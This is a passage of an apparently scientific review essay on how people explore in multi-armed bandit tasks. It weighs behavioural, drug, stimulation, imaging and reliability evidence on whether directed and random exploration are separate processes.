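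The full model led to the same conclusion. In long games, the influence of the payout gap on the evidence fell to 64.5% of its short-game value, while the threshold fell only to 93.3%. In the simplest version of the model, the first change raises decision noise by 55%, the second by 7%, and both together by 66%. In the choice model, the same people's decision noise in long games was more than twice its short-game level, so these two changes don't account for all of the increase.

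Response times can't show whether the reward signal got weaker or the noise around it got stronger, because only the ratio of the two affects behaviour. Wang and Wilson found indirect evidence in their repeated games. In their model, multiplying the payout gap by 0.645 is equivalent to keeping it fixed and dividing every other term by 0.645, so a weaker reward signal would make both kinds of noise, measured in points, grow by 55%. Both did grow by a similar proportion, which suggests that the signal weakened. If only the random noise in the brain had increased, the stimulus-driven noise would have stayed the same. This evidence depends on the stimulus-driven noise, which the method estimates less accurately than the random kind.

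A weaker reward signal would also inflate the measured information bonus. If a more informative machine is worth an extra 5 points to a player and payouts then lose about a third of their influence on her choices, her measured bonus rises to 7.8 points, even though she values information no more than before. Some of the rise in directed exploration in long games could therefore come from the same change that makes choices noisier. It can't explain the whole rise, because Feng and colleagues also found an increase when they measured the more informative machine's effect directly in the evidence rather than in points (t = 6.55).

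### Imprecise learning

Variability can also arise before the choice, while the player is still learning what each machine is worth. Suppose she thinks a machine averages 50 points, it gives 70 points, and she moves her estimate 30% of the way towards each new result. Her new estimate should be 56, but imprecise mental arithmetic might give her 53 or 60. She then picks the machine with the highest estimate, which may be the wrong one. An observer who calculates the estimates exactly would then think she was exploring, although she was trying to exploit.

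Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023), in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, fitted two-armed bandit choices with a model that has noise in both choosing and learning. The model represents noise in choosing with a softmax temperature, and noise in learning as an error added to each update. These errors tend to be larger when the result is further from what the player expected. Models with only one kind of noise fitted worse.

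People with noisier choices switched machines much more often (rank correlation 0.71), while those with noisier learning were somewhat less accurate but did not switch more. This makes sense because noise in a choice affects only that turn, while an error in an estimate lasts until new results correct it, so the player may stick with the wrong machine.

Lee and colleagues also changed the task to see whether noise in choice and noise in learning change together. In one condition the payouts varied more around fixed averages, and in another the averages drifted. Among the 154 people in the first dataset, drifting averages made choices more variable but learning more precise, and a person's change in one did not predict their change in the other. A second dataset of 142 people showed the same pattern. Noisier payouts with fixed averages had no significant effect on either kind of noise.

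So people seem to adjust how variably they choose separately from how precisely they learn. The standard Horizon Task analysis has only one noise parameter, which mixes the two. Players can see from the start how long a game will be, so they might pay less attention to the instructed payouts in long games, knowing that more results are coming. Their choices would then vary more, even if they weren't trying to explore. The repeated games can't rule this out, because a learning error that differs between the two copies of a game counts as random noise.

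Imprecision may also have advantages. Findling and Wyart (2024) report in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making* that moderate computation noise helps artificial neural networks handle uncertain conditions without extra training.

### Choosing as if one knew nothing

Unlike softmax and Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy choice sometimes ignores everything the chooser has learned. Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, call this value-free random exploration and argue that people use it alongside the more sophisticated kinds. With three options,

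P(choose x) = (1 − ε)·S(x) + ε/3

where S(x) is the probability that the chooser's usual rule gives to option x, and ε is again the share of random picks. If the usual rule gives a hopeless option a 0.1% chance and ε is 10%, the option's chance rises to 3.4%.

In their task, 60 people chose which of three trees to pick apples from, aiming for the largest apples. Some trees came with three sample apples on display and some with one. A poor tree also came with one sample, and a novel tree with none. As in the Horizon Task, players had either one pick or six, and the analysis used the first pick. The best model combined Thompson sampling, an ε parameter and a bonus for the novel tree. It predicted 55% of held-out choices, against 33% by chance.

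In an earlier report on the same kind of task, *Dissociating different forms of random exploration*, Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2019) also found that adding ε and a novelty bonus improved the fit. But their best model used an upper confidence bound with a softmax instead of Thompson sampling.

Choices of the poor tree are weak evidence for ε, because a softmax with a higher temperature can produce them too. In the 2019 version, the poor tree's average was only one unit below the next-worst tree's, on a scale from 2 to 10. Suppose a player values three trees at 7, 6.5 and 5.5. A softmax with a temperature of 0.5 picks the poor tree 3.5% of the time, and adding an ε of 10% raises that to 6.5%. Raising the temperature to 0.65 without ε gives 6.4%. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that ε helped less in a simple model with a softmax, probably because the softmax captured some of the same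 noise. They also showed people identical choices twice, but any kind of random noise can make answers inconsistent.

Some of these choices could also be lapses of attention. Dubois and colleagues reply that lapses should not depend on the horizon, whereas people chose the poor tree more often when they had six picks. That effect only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and the average rise in ε did not (p = 0.166, and p = 0.052 in the 2019 report). In the later paper, though, the change in ε varied with IQ. They also point out that these choices were no faster or slower than the rest, and that they became rarer under propranolol. This drug blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline and had not changed people's error rates in earlier studies. But *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* reports more decision noise under the same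 drug.

People might deliberately ignore what they know because, as *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* points out, doing so takes almost no computation and protects them if their earlier beliefs are wrong. However, the link to impulsivity in the paper's title is as consistent with careless choosing as with a strategy. People clearly sometimes pick poor options, but there is little evidence that they do so in order to explore.

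### Novelty seeking

Dubois and colleagues' model gives a novelty bonus only to options the player has never seen a result from. The bonus is a simpler substitute for the upper confidence bound, since the player has to remember only whether she has tried an option, not how uncertain she is about it. People chose the novel tree more often when they had six picks (p = 0.022), especially those with higher IQ. Once the model included this bonus and ε, combining Thompson sampling with the upper confidence bound no longer beat Thompson sampling alone.

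Some of what researchers measure as directed exploration may therefore be just a preference for options people haven't tried. This can't explain directed exploration in the Horizon Task, because players see at least one result from every machine before they choose freely.

Novelty and information usually go together, because people tend to know least about what they have seen least. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, separated them with a maze of 61 images. Each image had three disks under it, and clicking a disk led to another image. Six images formed a path to a reward and two were traps. Another fifty made up a random region, where one disk always led back to the path and the other two led to one of the fifty at random.

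A person who wants information should lose interest in the random region once she has worked out that two of the disks lead to random images, because there is little left to learn. A novelty seeker would stay interested, because with fifty images to see, each one remains fairly unfamiliar. Someone drawn to surprise would also keep coming back, since she can never predict the next image.

Participants knew that the maze contained three rewards, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and they had to reach any one of them five times. Modirshanechi and colleagues arranged the maze so that in practice each person would always find the same reward, which was worth 2 francs for some people, 3 for others and 4 for the rest. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found the 2-franc reward and had good reason to hope for a better one, while 17 had no reason to because they had already found the best reward.

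The 2-franc group searched longest and spent much of that time in the random region. Their searches got no shorter over the four remaining rounds. Few people can have been simply lost, because afterwards more than three quarters of the 57 participants correctly drew each link on the way from the traps to the last image before the reward, and 30 drew the whole route.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared learning models that differed only in what counted as a reward besides money. The model that rewarded novelty explained most people's choices better than models that rewarded information, surprise, or money alone. By the fifth round, it predicted over 60% of individual clicks, compared with 33% for guessing.

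If the result holds up, novelty seeking is a separate kind of exploration that looks like directed exploration in simpler tasks. These people's exploration wasn't random, because they were aiming at something. It wasn't directed exploration either, because they kept returning to a place where they had little left to learn.

It comes from a single maze, however, and from a model with about 30 fitted parameters, which Modirshanechi and colleagues regard as a summary of the data more than a theory of how people think. The 2-franc group also had a good reason to search that didn't depend on a taste for novelty. They knew that two better rewards existed, and the random region was the largest place to look for them. The 4-franc group lacked that reason and searched less, although some of them still went back to the random region.

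## What does the brain evidence show?

If directed and random exploration have separate causes in the brain, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other. Only an intervention, such as a drug or a magnetic pulse, can test this directly. A brain scan can show that a region is more active when people explore, but it can't show that they would explore less without that region.

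### Stimulating the frontal pole

The frontopolar cortex is the foremost part of the brain, just behind the forehead. Zajkowski and colleagues dampened activity on its right side with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces brief magnetic pulses. They gave 600 pulses in 40 seconds, which can make brain tissue less excitable for up to 50 minutes. Participants then began the Horizon Task, which took about 43 minutes. In a control session at least five days before or after, the same participants received the pulses at the top of the head instead.

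Of the 31 volunteers, 25 provided complete data. After frontopolar stimulation, they chose the more informative machine less often in long games (t = 2.62), but not in short ones. The average drop was about half its standard deviation across people. In the fitted model, the information bonus in long games fell by about 4.8 points. Neither how often people chose worse-looking machines nor the fitted decision noise clearly changed.

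This study is the best single piece of evidence that one kind of exploration can change without the other, but its estimates are not very precise. The task measures directed exploration as the difference in bonus between long and short games. That difference fell by about 3.1 points, with a 94% probability under the model that it fell at all. With 25 people, a study of this design has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of nearly 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect on random exploration.

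There is also some doubt about what the stimulation disrupted. The pulses can reach neighbouring regions, and Zajkowski and colleagues point out that similar stimulation of the left frontal pole changed blood flow as far away as the amygdala. Their version of the task also removed earlier payouts from the screen, so players had to remember them. If stimulation made players forget which machine they had seen only once, the bonus would shrink without any change in how much they wanted information.

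Timokhov, Timashkov and Zinchenko (2025), in *No effect of preliminarily simulated cathodal HD-tDCS on the frontopolar cortex*, tried to inhibit the same region with a weak electric current. Their 42 participants learned which buttons went with which numbers and had to notice when the correct combination changed. Real and sham stimulation led to similar numbers of exploratory choices (p = 0.70). This is only weak evidence against the magnetic study, because the task doesn't separate directed from random exploration. The current may also have been too weak, since it had no detectable effect on blood oxygen measured at the forehead.

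### Noradrenaline

The locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem, releases the chemical messenger noradrenaline across much of the brain. According to adaptive gain theory, a steadily high level of noradrenaline makes behaviour more variable and helps an animal stop what it is doing. A drug that raises noradrenaline should therefore increase random exploration.

In *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, Christopher Warren and colleagues tested this prediction in 22 students. Each student attended two sessions a week apart, taking 40 mg of atomoxetine, which slows the removal of noradrenaline, in one and a placebo in the other. Neither the students nor the experimenters knew which was which. The students played a version of the Horizon Task with one, six or eleven free choices.

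Atomoxetine had no detectable effect on the information bonus (p = 0.60). Decision noise generally rose less with the horizon under the drug (p < 0.01), the opposite of the predicted effect. The table shows the rise in noise, in points, calculated from the published group averages.

| Games compared | Placebo | Atomoxetine |
|---|---|---|
| Equal information, 1 against 6 choices | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Equal information, 1 against 11 choices | 5.4 | 2.7 |
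| Unequal information, 1 against 6 choices | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Unequal information, 1 against 11 choices | 4.4 | 2.5 |

The first row is the comparison that most Horizon Task studies use for random exploration, and there the rise was slightly larger under atomoxetine. Part of the overall effect comes from the short games, where noise tended to be higher under the drug. Each student played only 20 games of each type per session, and the statistical test unusually treated the conditions as if different people had taken part in each. Warren and colleagues argue that this makes the test conservative, but they call their evidence preliminary.

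They suggest several reasons why the effect might have been the opposite of what was predicted. Noradrenaline may reduce decision noise. The students started the task three hours into the session, so they may have been tired, and atomoxetine may have brought a low level of noradrenaline back to normal. Or the drug may have strengthened the short bursts of noradrenaline that accompany important events and that the theory links to exploitation. The drug also raises dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, so noradrenaline may not be responsible for the effect.

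Other experiments don't settle the question. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study that found no effect of reboxetine, a drug that works in a similar way. But that study compared different groups of people and used a task that mixes the two kinds of exploration. In rodents playing against a computer opponent, however, boosting noradrenaline release in the anterior cingulate cortex made choices more random, as the theory predicts.

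### Dopamine

Dopamine is best known for its part in learning from rewards. In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues (2020) tested 31 healthy men once on levodopa, from which the brain makes dopamine; once on haloperidol, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor; and once on a placebo. In each session, each man made 300 choices among four machines whose payouts drifted over time. Chakroun and colleagues expected levodopa to increase both directed and random exploration and haloperidol to reduce them.

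Levodopa reduced directed exploration. Compared with placebo, it lowered the share of choices that went to the most uncertain machine over a better-looking one by 2.8 percentage points (p < 0.001), and it also lowered the fitted uncertainty bonus. The share of random exploratory choices did not clearly change (p = 0.58). Haloperidol had no clear effect on either kind of exploration, possibly because low doses can increase dopamine release as well as block its effects.

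*Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* (Meder, Sterf and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine-producing cells. The study tested 34 patients after a dose of levodopa, another 34 shortly before their next dose was due, and 35 people with nerve damage outside the brain. Participants searched a grid of 64 tiles for points, with 25 clicks per round. Nearby tiles tended to give similar rewards, and participants could click a good tile again.

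Patients waiting for their next dose of levodopa returned to a tile they had already opened in 3% of their choices, compared with 16% for patients who had just taken the drug and 26% for the comparison group. In a fitted model, a larger uncertainty bonus accounted for much of this difference. Average decision noise was similar in all three groups.

A link between levodopa and directed exploration is more believable because the results in healthy men and patients agree. But the patient study compared different people, and its measure of directed exploration could include other behaviour. The patients without a recent dose mostly opened tiles next to the last one and hardly adjusted to the reward it had given. Since unopened tiles are the uncertain ones, a habit of opening the next tile along could look like a preference for uncertainty.

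Both studies also measured random exploration as the overall level of decision noise. Neither tested whether a drug changes how much the noise rises with the horizon. Chakroun and colleagues tried extending their model with noise that grows with total uncertainty, but this made its predictions slightly worse.

Evidence from rats suggests a different role for dopamine. In *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats*, Cinotti, Fresno and colleagues (2019) report that blocking dopamine receptors greatly increased random choices without harming learning. The discrepancy may be due to differences in species, drug, dose or task.

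### Dopamine genes

Researchers can also study dopamine by comparing people with different versions of a gene, though this evidence is weaker because people who differ in one gene also differ in many other ways. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras compared the 116 people who played the safe and variable machines by their versions of two genes. COMT mainly affects dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. DARPP-32 affects how cells respond to dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is important for reward learning.

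People with the COMT variant linked to more prefrontal dopamine had a stronger preference for the machine they knew less about (p < 0.005). Their choices were also noisier overall, but the noise did not depend more strongly on total uncertainty (p = 0.37).

The DARPP-32 result is harder to interpret. People with the variant linked to stronger dopamine signalling in the striatum showed a larger difference between how consistently they chose between two safe machines and how consistently they chose between two variable ones (p < 0.0001). Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras describe this as reduced random exploration, but they define random exploration as the effect of total uncertainty on the randomness of choices, so a larger difference means more of it. The difference was larger mainly because these people chose more consistently between two safe machines. They also appeared to show less directed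 exploration when the types of game were compared, but the choice-by-choice model did not confirm this (p = 0.56).

These results are consistent with the levodopa studies if dopamine encourages directed exploration in the prefrontal cortex and discourages it in the striatum, where levodopa probably has most of its effect. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the genetic evidence for it is weak. Only 27 people had the less common COMT type, and Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras say their sample is small by the standards of behavioural genetics.

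### Recordings from prefrontal cortex

Recordings in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* show that frontopolar activity on exploratory choices began to differ from activity on exploitative ones about 580 milliseconds into the decision. This was well before people responded, which took 970 milliseconds on average. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, two regions that help to represent value, stayed much closer to its usual course.

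This timing is consistent with the frontopolar cortex helping to start exploration, but it doesn't show that the region is necessary. The task also involved exploration driven by novelty, which isn't necessarily a search for information.

Researchers can record from single cells in monkeys. *Neurons in the monkey frontopolar cortex encode learning stage and goal* reports cells whose activity reflects the animal's current goal and how far it has got in learning a problem. Monkeys in such tasks typically try the options for a few turns and then settle on the best one, so a signal for the stage of learning would also differ between exploring and exploiting. This signal could help the animal decide when to stop exploring, or it could just register that the animal has learned the answer. Jahn, Grohn and colleagues (2023), in *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic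 exploration*, also link prefrontal activity in monkeys to purposeful exploration.

### Brain scans

Much of the interest in the frontopolar cortex goes back to a 2006 brain-imaging study by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues. People chose among four machines with drifting payouts, and a fitted model estimated which one each person thought was best. Daw and colleagues counted any other choice as exploratory and found more frontopolar activity on those choices. This definition covers both directed and random exploration.

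Chakroun and colleagues used the same task and again found more activity in the frontopolar cortex during exploratory choices. They also found more in the intraparietal sulcus, the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. When they divided exploratory choices into directed and random ones, they found no difference in brain activity between the two. Directed and random exploration could still work differently within the same regions, since brain imaging averages over many cells and could miss the difference. But this result doesn't support the idea that they happen in different regions.

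David Badre and colleagues proposed a more specific hypothesis in 2012. They linked relative uncertainty to the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, part of the frontal pole, and total uncertainty to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies further back. If the upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling describe how people explore, these regions could supply the signals for directed and random exploration, respectively.

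Tomov and colleagues tested both locations in the 31 people who played with safe and variable machines in the scanner:

| Region | Relative uncertainty | Total uncertainty | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rostrolateral | p = 0.003 | p = 0.58 | p = 0.006 |
| Right dorsolateral | p = 0.48 | p = 0.002 | p = 0.09 |

The rostrolateral region responded more strongly to relative than to total uncertainty. The evidence that the dorsolateral region responds more strongly to total uncertainty is weaker, because the direct comparison was not significant. When Tomov and colleagues searched the whole brain instead of testing the location from 2012, the rostrolateral result was not significant after correction for the many places examined. Total uncertainty was associated with activity in several other areas, including the insula and parietal cortex.

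The researchers also tested whether brain activity could help predict people's choices. Adding an estimate of total uncertainty from the dorsolateral region improved the choice model by 51 points on a standard measure that penalises extra complexity, while adding an estimate of relative uncertainty from the rostrolateral region improved it by only 3. Estimating each kind of uncertainty from the other region made the model worse. This pattern fits the proposed division of labour, but the evidence linking the rostrolateral region to directed exploration is slight.

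The rostrolateral signal has another limitation. Tomov and colleagues looked for activity that followed the size of the difference in uncertainty between the machines, regardless of which machine was less known. Directed exploration also requires knowing which machine that is.

The levodopa study complicates the division further. In an exploratory analysis, Chakroun and colleagues found that levodopa weakened the link between total uncertainty and activity in the insula and anterior cingulate cortex, although only a small area in the left posterior insula remained significant after whole-brain correction. If total uncertainty mainly drives random exploration, weakening its signal should have changed random exploration, but directed exploration fell instead.

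Across many imaging studies, brain activity during exploration and exploitation looks more alike than different. *Meta-Analysis Reveals That Explore-Exploit Decisions are Dissociable by Activation* concludes that the two are "not reliable opponent processes", though it found stronger activity during exploration in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, anterior insula and dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. The frontopolar cortex was not among these regions, perhaps because the tasks differed so much.

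### Pupils

Pupil size varies with activity in the locus coeruleus, so researchers use it as an indirect measure of noradrenaline. Fan and colleagues found in 2023 that people's pupils were larger when total uncertainty was higher, and that larger pupils were associated with more random exploration. Adaptive gain theory would predict this.

A newer experiment gives the theory less support. In *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors*, Gili Barkay and colleagues measured the pupils of 35 people during 320 games of the Horizon Task. Pupils were slightly larger when people chose the lower-value machine, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.086). Neither the horizon nor the gap in value affected pupil size on those choices.

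Barkay and colleagues report that when people chose the better machine, their pupils were larger if the machines were close in value and if only one choice remained. They suggest that pupil size reflects how much effort a decision deserves, and that the last choice deserves more because a mistake can't be corrected. If pupil size mainly tracked a signal for random exploration, pupils should have been larger in long games, where choices are noisier.

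The horizon result needs checking, however, because the published coefficient in the main analysis has the opposite sign from what the coding described in the methods implies. A separate analysis of the moments before each response does support the reported direction. Barkay and colleagues also counted every choice of the lower-value machine as exploration, so their results can't show whether pupils respond differently to directed and random exploration.

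### Two systems, or one with two outputs?

The intervention studies give the clearest evidence on whether directed and random exploration are separate, but their measures differed, especially those labeled "random exploration".

| Intervention | People | Directed exploration | Random exploration | Measure of random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontopolar stimulation | 25, each tested twice | fell | no clear change | rise in noise with the horizon |
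| Atomoxetine | 22, each tested twice | no clear change | fell in most comparisons | rise in noise with the horizon |
| Levodopa in healthy men | 31, each tested three times | fell | no clear change | overall noise |
| Levodopa in Parkinson's | 34 on, 34 off | lower on the drug | no clear difference | overall noise |

In three of these studies, only directed exploration changed. Even a single system could produce this pattern if computing an information bonus is more demanding than making choices noisier, and is therefore easier to disrupt. This explanation fits the Parkinson's result less well, because the fitted bonus was larger in the patients with less dopamine.

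An intervention that reliably changed only random exploration would be better evidence for two systems. Atomoxetine is the only candidate in the table, and its effect was inconsistent and in the unexpected direction. Tomov and colleagues propose disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which should change random but not directed exploration if their account is right.

Directed and random exploration may also share a cause. Among 277 people who played the Horizon Task, Zajkowski and colleagues found that those who showed more directed exploration also tended to show more random exploration (r = 0.29). They suggest that a shared drive to explore may set the level of both, while different systems carry them out. Feng and colleagues found that payouts had less influence on choices in long games, and this could also raise both measures.

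These results fit a shared control system with partly separate mechanisms better than two fully independent systems, but the samples are too small to be confident. A study that tests each person twice would need about 90 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Showing that an intervention affects one kind of exploration more than the other would usually take more people, because that comparison includes the measurement error of both.

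### Why a location is not a design

Zajkowski and colleagues note that other studies have connected the frontopolar cortex with tracking the best unchosen option and with judging how reliable alternative strategies are. Its activity during exploration could reflect either of these, or relative uncertainty, and each suggests a different program. An engineer therefore could not work out what to program from even a firm link between the region and directed exploration.

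A brain scan could show activity in the same place for people following any of three different rules for when to switch options, even though those rules can lead a program to behave differently. Suppose the program must choose between an option that has averaged 60 points over nine tries and one that scored 55 on its only try. If it adds a large enough bonus for uncertainty, it takes the second option. If it only tracks the best alternative's estimated value, it stays with the first until that estimate exceeds 60. If it monitors whether its current strategy is still working, it also stays with the first, but only until the results get worse.

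An engineer would need to know how large the information bonus should be, how it should change with the horizon, and how to estimate uncertainty when there are too many options to count. Behavioural experiments can help with the first two, because they measure how choices change when the horizon or the amount of information changes. Whether the brain handles directed and random exploration separately matters much less for software, because a program can calculate the bonus and add noise in the same line of code or in separate modules and make the same choices.

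## Do people consistently seek what they are uncertain about?

According to most accounts of human exploration, people do consistently seek what they are uncertain about. Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking*, call the evidence that people use both directed and random exploration "overwhelming", and their own results fit that description. They gave the Horizon Task to 416 people, whose information bonus averaged −0.7 points in short games and 5.5 points in long ones, an increase nearly eleven times its standard error.

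Other researchers have found that people ignore uncertainty or avoid it, and *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* described the evidence as mixed in 2012. People also varied widely in Smith and colleagues' study, where the bonus rose by 6.3 points on average but the standard deviation of that rise across people was 11.8. If the rises follow a bell curve, about 30% of the players had a smaller bonus in long games than in short ones. Either those people really avoid information when they could use it, or the task measures individuals badly.

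### The same people, six weeks later

In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025), Kristin Witte, Mirko Thalmann and Eric Schulz gave three bandit tasks to 236 people and retested 175 of them six weeks later. The first was a Horizon Task with 80 games. The second was a version of Gershman's two-armed bandit in which some average payoffs drifted, without labels showing which. The third was the restless bandit that Daw and colleagues used, which has four machines with drifting payoffs. Participants made 200 choices in this task.

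The table shows how reliable the scores were. A reliability of 1 means that everyone kept their place relative to the others, and 0 means that the scores from one session did not predict those from the next.

| Score | Reliability over six weeks |
|---|---|
| Horizon Task, random exploration | 0.11 |
| Horizon Task, directed exploration | 0.30 |
| Two-armed bandit, influence of payouts | 0.47 |
| Two-armed bandit, directed exploration | 0.51 |
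| Restless bandit, influence of payouts | 0.47 |
| Restless bandit, directed exploration | 0.51 |
| How often people switched machines, all tasks | 0.56 to 0.69 |

Decision noise is higher when payouts influence choices less, and random exploration in the Horizon Task is measured as the change in that influence between short and long games. Counting how often people switched was more reliable than any of the fitted scores. The same people's questionnaires and memory tests all had reliabilities above 0.7.

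If seeking out uncertainty were a general trait, people who did so in one task should also do so in the others. Scores for directed exploration in the two-armed and restless bandits correlated at 0.39, but the Horizon Task score correlated with them at only 0.12 and 0.17.

Whether people sought uncertainty varied between tasks. In the restless bandit, people on average avoided the machines they knew less about, in both sessions. In the two-armed bandit, they favoured the less-known machine at first but turned against it after about five choices. In the Horizon Task, as usual, people found the less-known machine more attractive in long games than in short ones, in both sessions. But when Witte and colleagues looked at the long games alone, they found almost no preference for it. Their estimates imply that when the two machines had paid the same on average, people chose the less-known one about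 54% of the time in the first session and 48% in the second. The longer horizon mostly stopped people from avoiding the less-known machine.

Smith and colleagues' players clearly favoured the less-known machine in long games. However, they could see all the earlier payouts on the screen, while Witte and colleagues' players had to remember them. Both experiments support the claim that people become more willing to try a less-known option when they can use what they learn. Only Smith and colleagues' experiment supports the stronger claim that people prefer such options.

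### Solid averages, shaky individual scores

The same data can show a large group effect and low reliability. Suppose that everyone's information bonus really rises by 6 points in long games, and that the task measures each person's rise with a standard error of 12 points. With 100 players, the standard error of the average is 1.2 points, so the effect is clear. But every measured difference between players is error, so the reliability is zero. Experimenters tend to pick tasks in which nearly everyone responds the same way, which helps them detect an effect but makes it hard to rank people by its size.

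Subtracting one score from another makes the problem worse. Suppose that scores in short games and in long games each have a variance of 100, of which 70 comes from lasting differences between people and 30 from noise. Each score then has a reliability of 0.70. Suppose also that the two scores correlate at 0.5, because people who like unfamiliar machines in short games tend to like them in long games too. Subtraction removes what the scores share, so the lasting variance falls to 70 + 70 − 2 × 50, or 40. The noise in the two scores is independent, so it adds up to 60. The reliability of the difference is therefore only 0.40. In general, for two scores with equal variance and equal reliability,

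reliability of the difference = (ρ − r) / (1 − r)

where ρ is the reliability of each score and r is the correlation between them.

This accounts well for the poor reliability of random exploration. When Witte and colleagues dropped the subtraction and used only the long games, reliability rose from 0.11 to 0.61 for the influence of payouts. But it fell from 0.30 to 0.18 for directed exploration, so subtraction can't be the main problem with that measure. One likely cause is that each person played only 20 long games with unequal information.

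People may also behave differently from one session to the next. Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, found that how often a person switched options in a bandit task was very consistent within a session (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but correlated at only 0.51 between sessions. Because the measure was already so consistent within a session, adding more games to each session would not fix the lower correlation between sessions.

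### A proposed remedy

Witte and colleagues recommend three changes. The first is to use only the long games. The second is to drop the total-uncertainty term from the model of the two-armed bandit, because it overlaps so heavily with the plain difference in value that the two can't be told apart. The third is to give people several tasks and estimate what their scores have in common, which removes the quirks of any single task.

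Together, these changes produced a stable measure of how strongly payouts guide a person's choices, with a correlation of 0.78 over six weeks. They improved the measurement of directed exploration less. Its combined score depended mostly on the restless bandit and hardly at all on the Horizon Task, and a model with both directed and random exploration could be fitted only to the second session. That model's results did support two separate strategies, though, rather than a single tendency to explore.

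The remedy also has drawbacks. Without the short games as a baseline, the score again mixes exploration with a general liking for the unfamiliar. Dropping the total-uncertainty term removes random exploration, in Gershman's sense, from the model.

Even the improved scores may partly measure working memory, the ability to hold and update information over a few seconds. The combined score for the influence of payouts had a correlation of 0.37 with working memory. The score for directed exploration had a correlation of 0.16, which is statistically significant but corresponds to less than 3% of the variance. All three bandits required people to remember past payouts, so some link with memory is unsurprising.

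### Does seeking information pay?

In Witte and colleagues' simulations of the Horizon Task, a larger preference for the less-known machine made no difference to earnings. The machines were easy enough to tell apart that one more look at the less-known one never changed which seemed better. When they repeated the simulations with the noisier payouts from Zajkowski and colleagues' experiment, the extra look changed which machine seemed better in 12.5% of long games with unequal information (a correction in 9.3% and a new mistake in 3.2%).

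Smith and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Players with a long-game bonus of about 6.8 points chose the better machine most often. But this compares different people, and attentive players may both seek information sensibly and choose well for other reasons. The simulations change only the bonus, so they are better evidence of how the bonus itself affects performance.

In the restless bandit, by contrast, people avoided uncertainty even though seeking it would have raised their earnings a good deal. Players therefore don't seem to adjust their exploration to what it earns in each task. However, Witte and colleagues point out that the best strategy usually earns only a few cents more than a rule of thumb.

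### Turning back when uncertainty is highest

In a bandit task, people who avoid a less-known machine may just want the money from the better one. Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026) removed that motive in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*. Their 194 players learned about four tables, each with two decks of cards in two colours. On every turn, a player saw two of the tables, chose one and turned over a card from one of its decks, which earned her nothing. After a random number of turns, she was asked which deck at each table held more of a winning colour, and she earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

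Abir and colleagues measured uncertainty about a table as

H = −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability, for an ideal observer who has seen the same cards, that the first deck has more of a given colour. H is zero when the observer is sure and 0.69 when she has no idea, so the total for two tables can reach 1.39.

Players generally chose the table they were less sure about. But when their total uncertainty across the two tables exceeded about 1.28, they preferred the table they knew better. This happened in about a fifth of choices. A total of 1.28 is very close to complete ignorance. At that level, a player is only about 66% sure of the right deck on each table, roughly as sure as they would be after seeing one card per table.

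Abir and colleagues attribute the reversal to limited mental capacity. A player who keeps opening new tables must remember a little evidence about many decks at once, while one who returns to a familiar table can first form a firm impression of it. They leave open whether the limit lies in storing the cards, recalling them or judging how uncertain one is.

Several other explanations fit less well. Nothing a player could learn about the cards was bad news, so fear of bad news can't be the reason. Abir and colleagues found the reversal just as clearly after allowing for the turn number, which they needed to check because uncertainty is highest early in a round. Players tended to choose the same table twice in a row, and including this habit in the model reduced the estimated reversal by about a quarter. Forgetting made choices more random when players had not visited the tables for a while,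 but it did not turn them towards the better-known table.

It is harder to dismiss the possibility that players return to the better-known table because they want to learn as much as possible from the next card. That table can be the more informative choice, because a comparison needs cards from both decks. Suppose a player has seen nothing on table 1 and one orange card from the first deck on table 2. A card from table 1 would reduce her uncertainty by 0.057, while a card from the second deck on table 2 would reduce it by 0.065 on average. Abir and colleagues found that uncertainty predicted choices better than expected information gain did, but they compared the two across all choices together, so information gain may still explain part of the reversal.

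The evidence that avoiding uncertainty saves effort is indirect. Players were quicker when they repeated a choice, and those who repeated more also began avoiding uncertainty at a lower level of total uncertainty (r = −0.60). It is also unclear whether avoidance hurts performance. Players who avoided uncertainty more did better on the test, but they also sought it more the rest of the time. Among players who sought it equally, those who avoided it more did worse. An earlier sample of 62 people showed no clear relationship either way. Leaving the turned cards in view would test the capacity account directly. If memory is the limit, players should then avoid uncertainty less often.

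Limited capacity could help explain behavior in the restless bandit, where four machines with drifting payoffs keep total uncertainty high. It doesn't explain behavior in the two-armed bandit, where people began to avoid the less-known machine only after several choices, when total uncertainty had fallen. With fewer choices left, information was less useful to them, so they had more reason to take the reward.

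### Seekers and avoiders

Some of the disagreement may come from averaging. If half of a group adds 5 points to the less-known option and the other half subtracts 5, the average bonus is zero, and a researcher could conclude that uncertainty doesn't matter to anyone.

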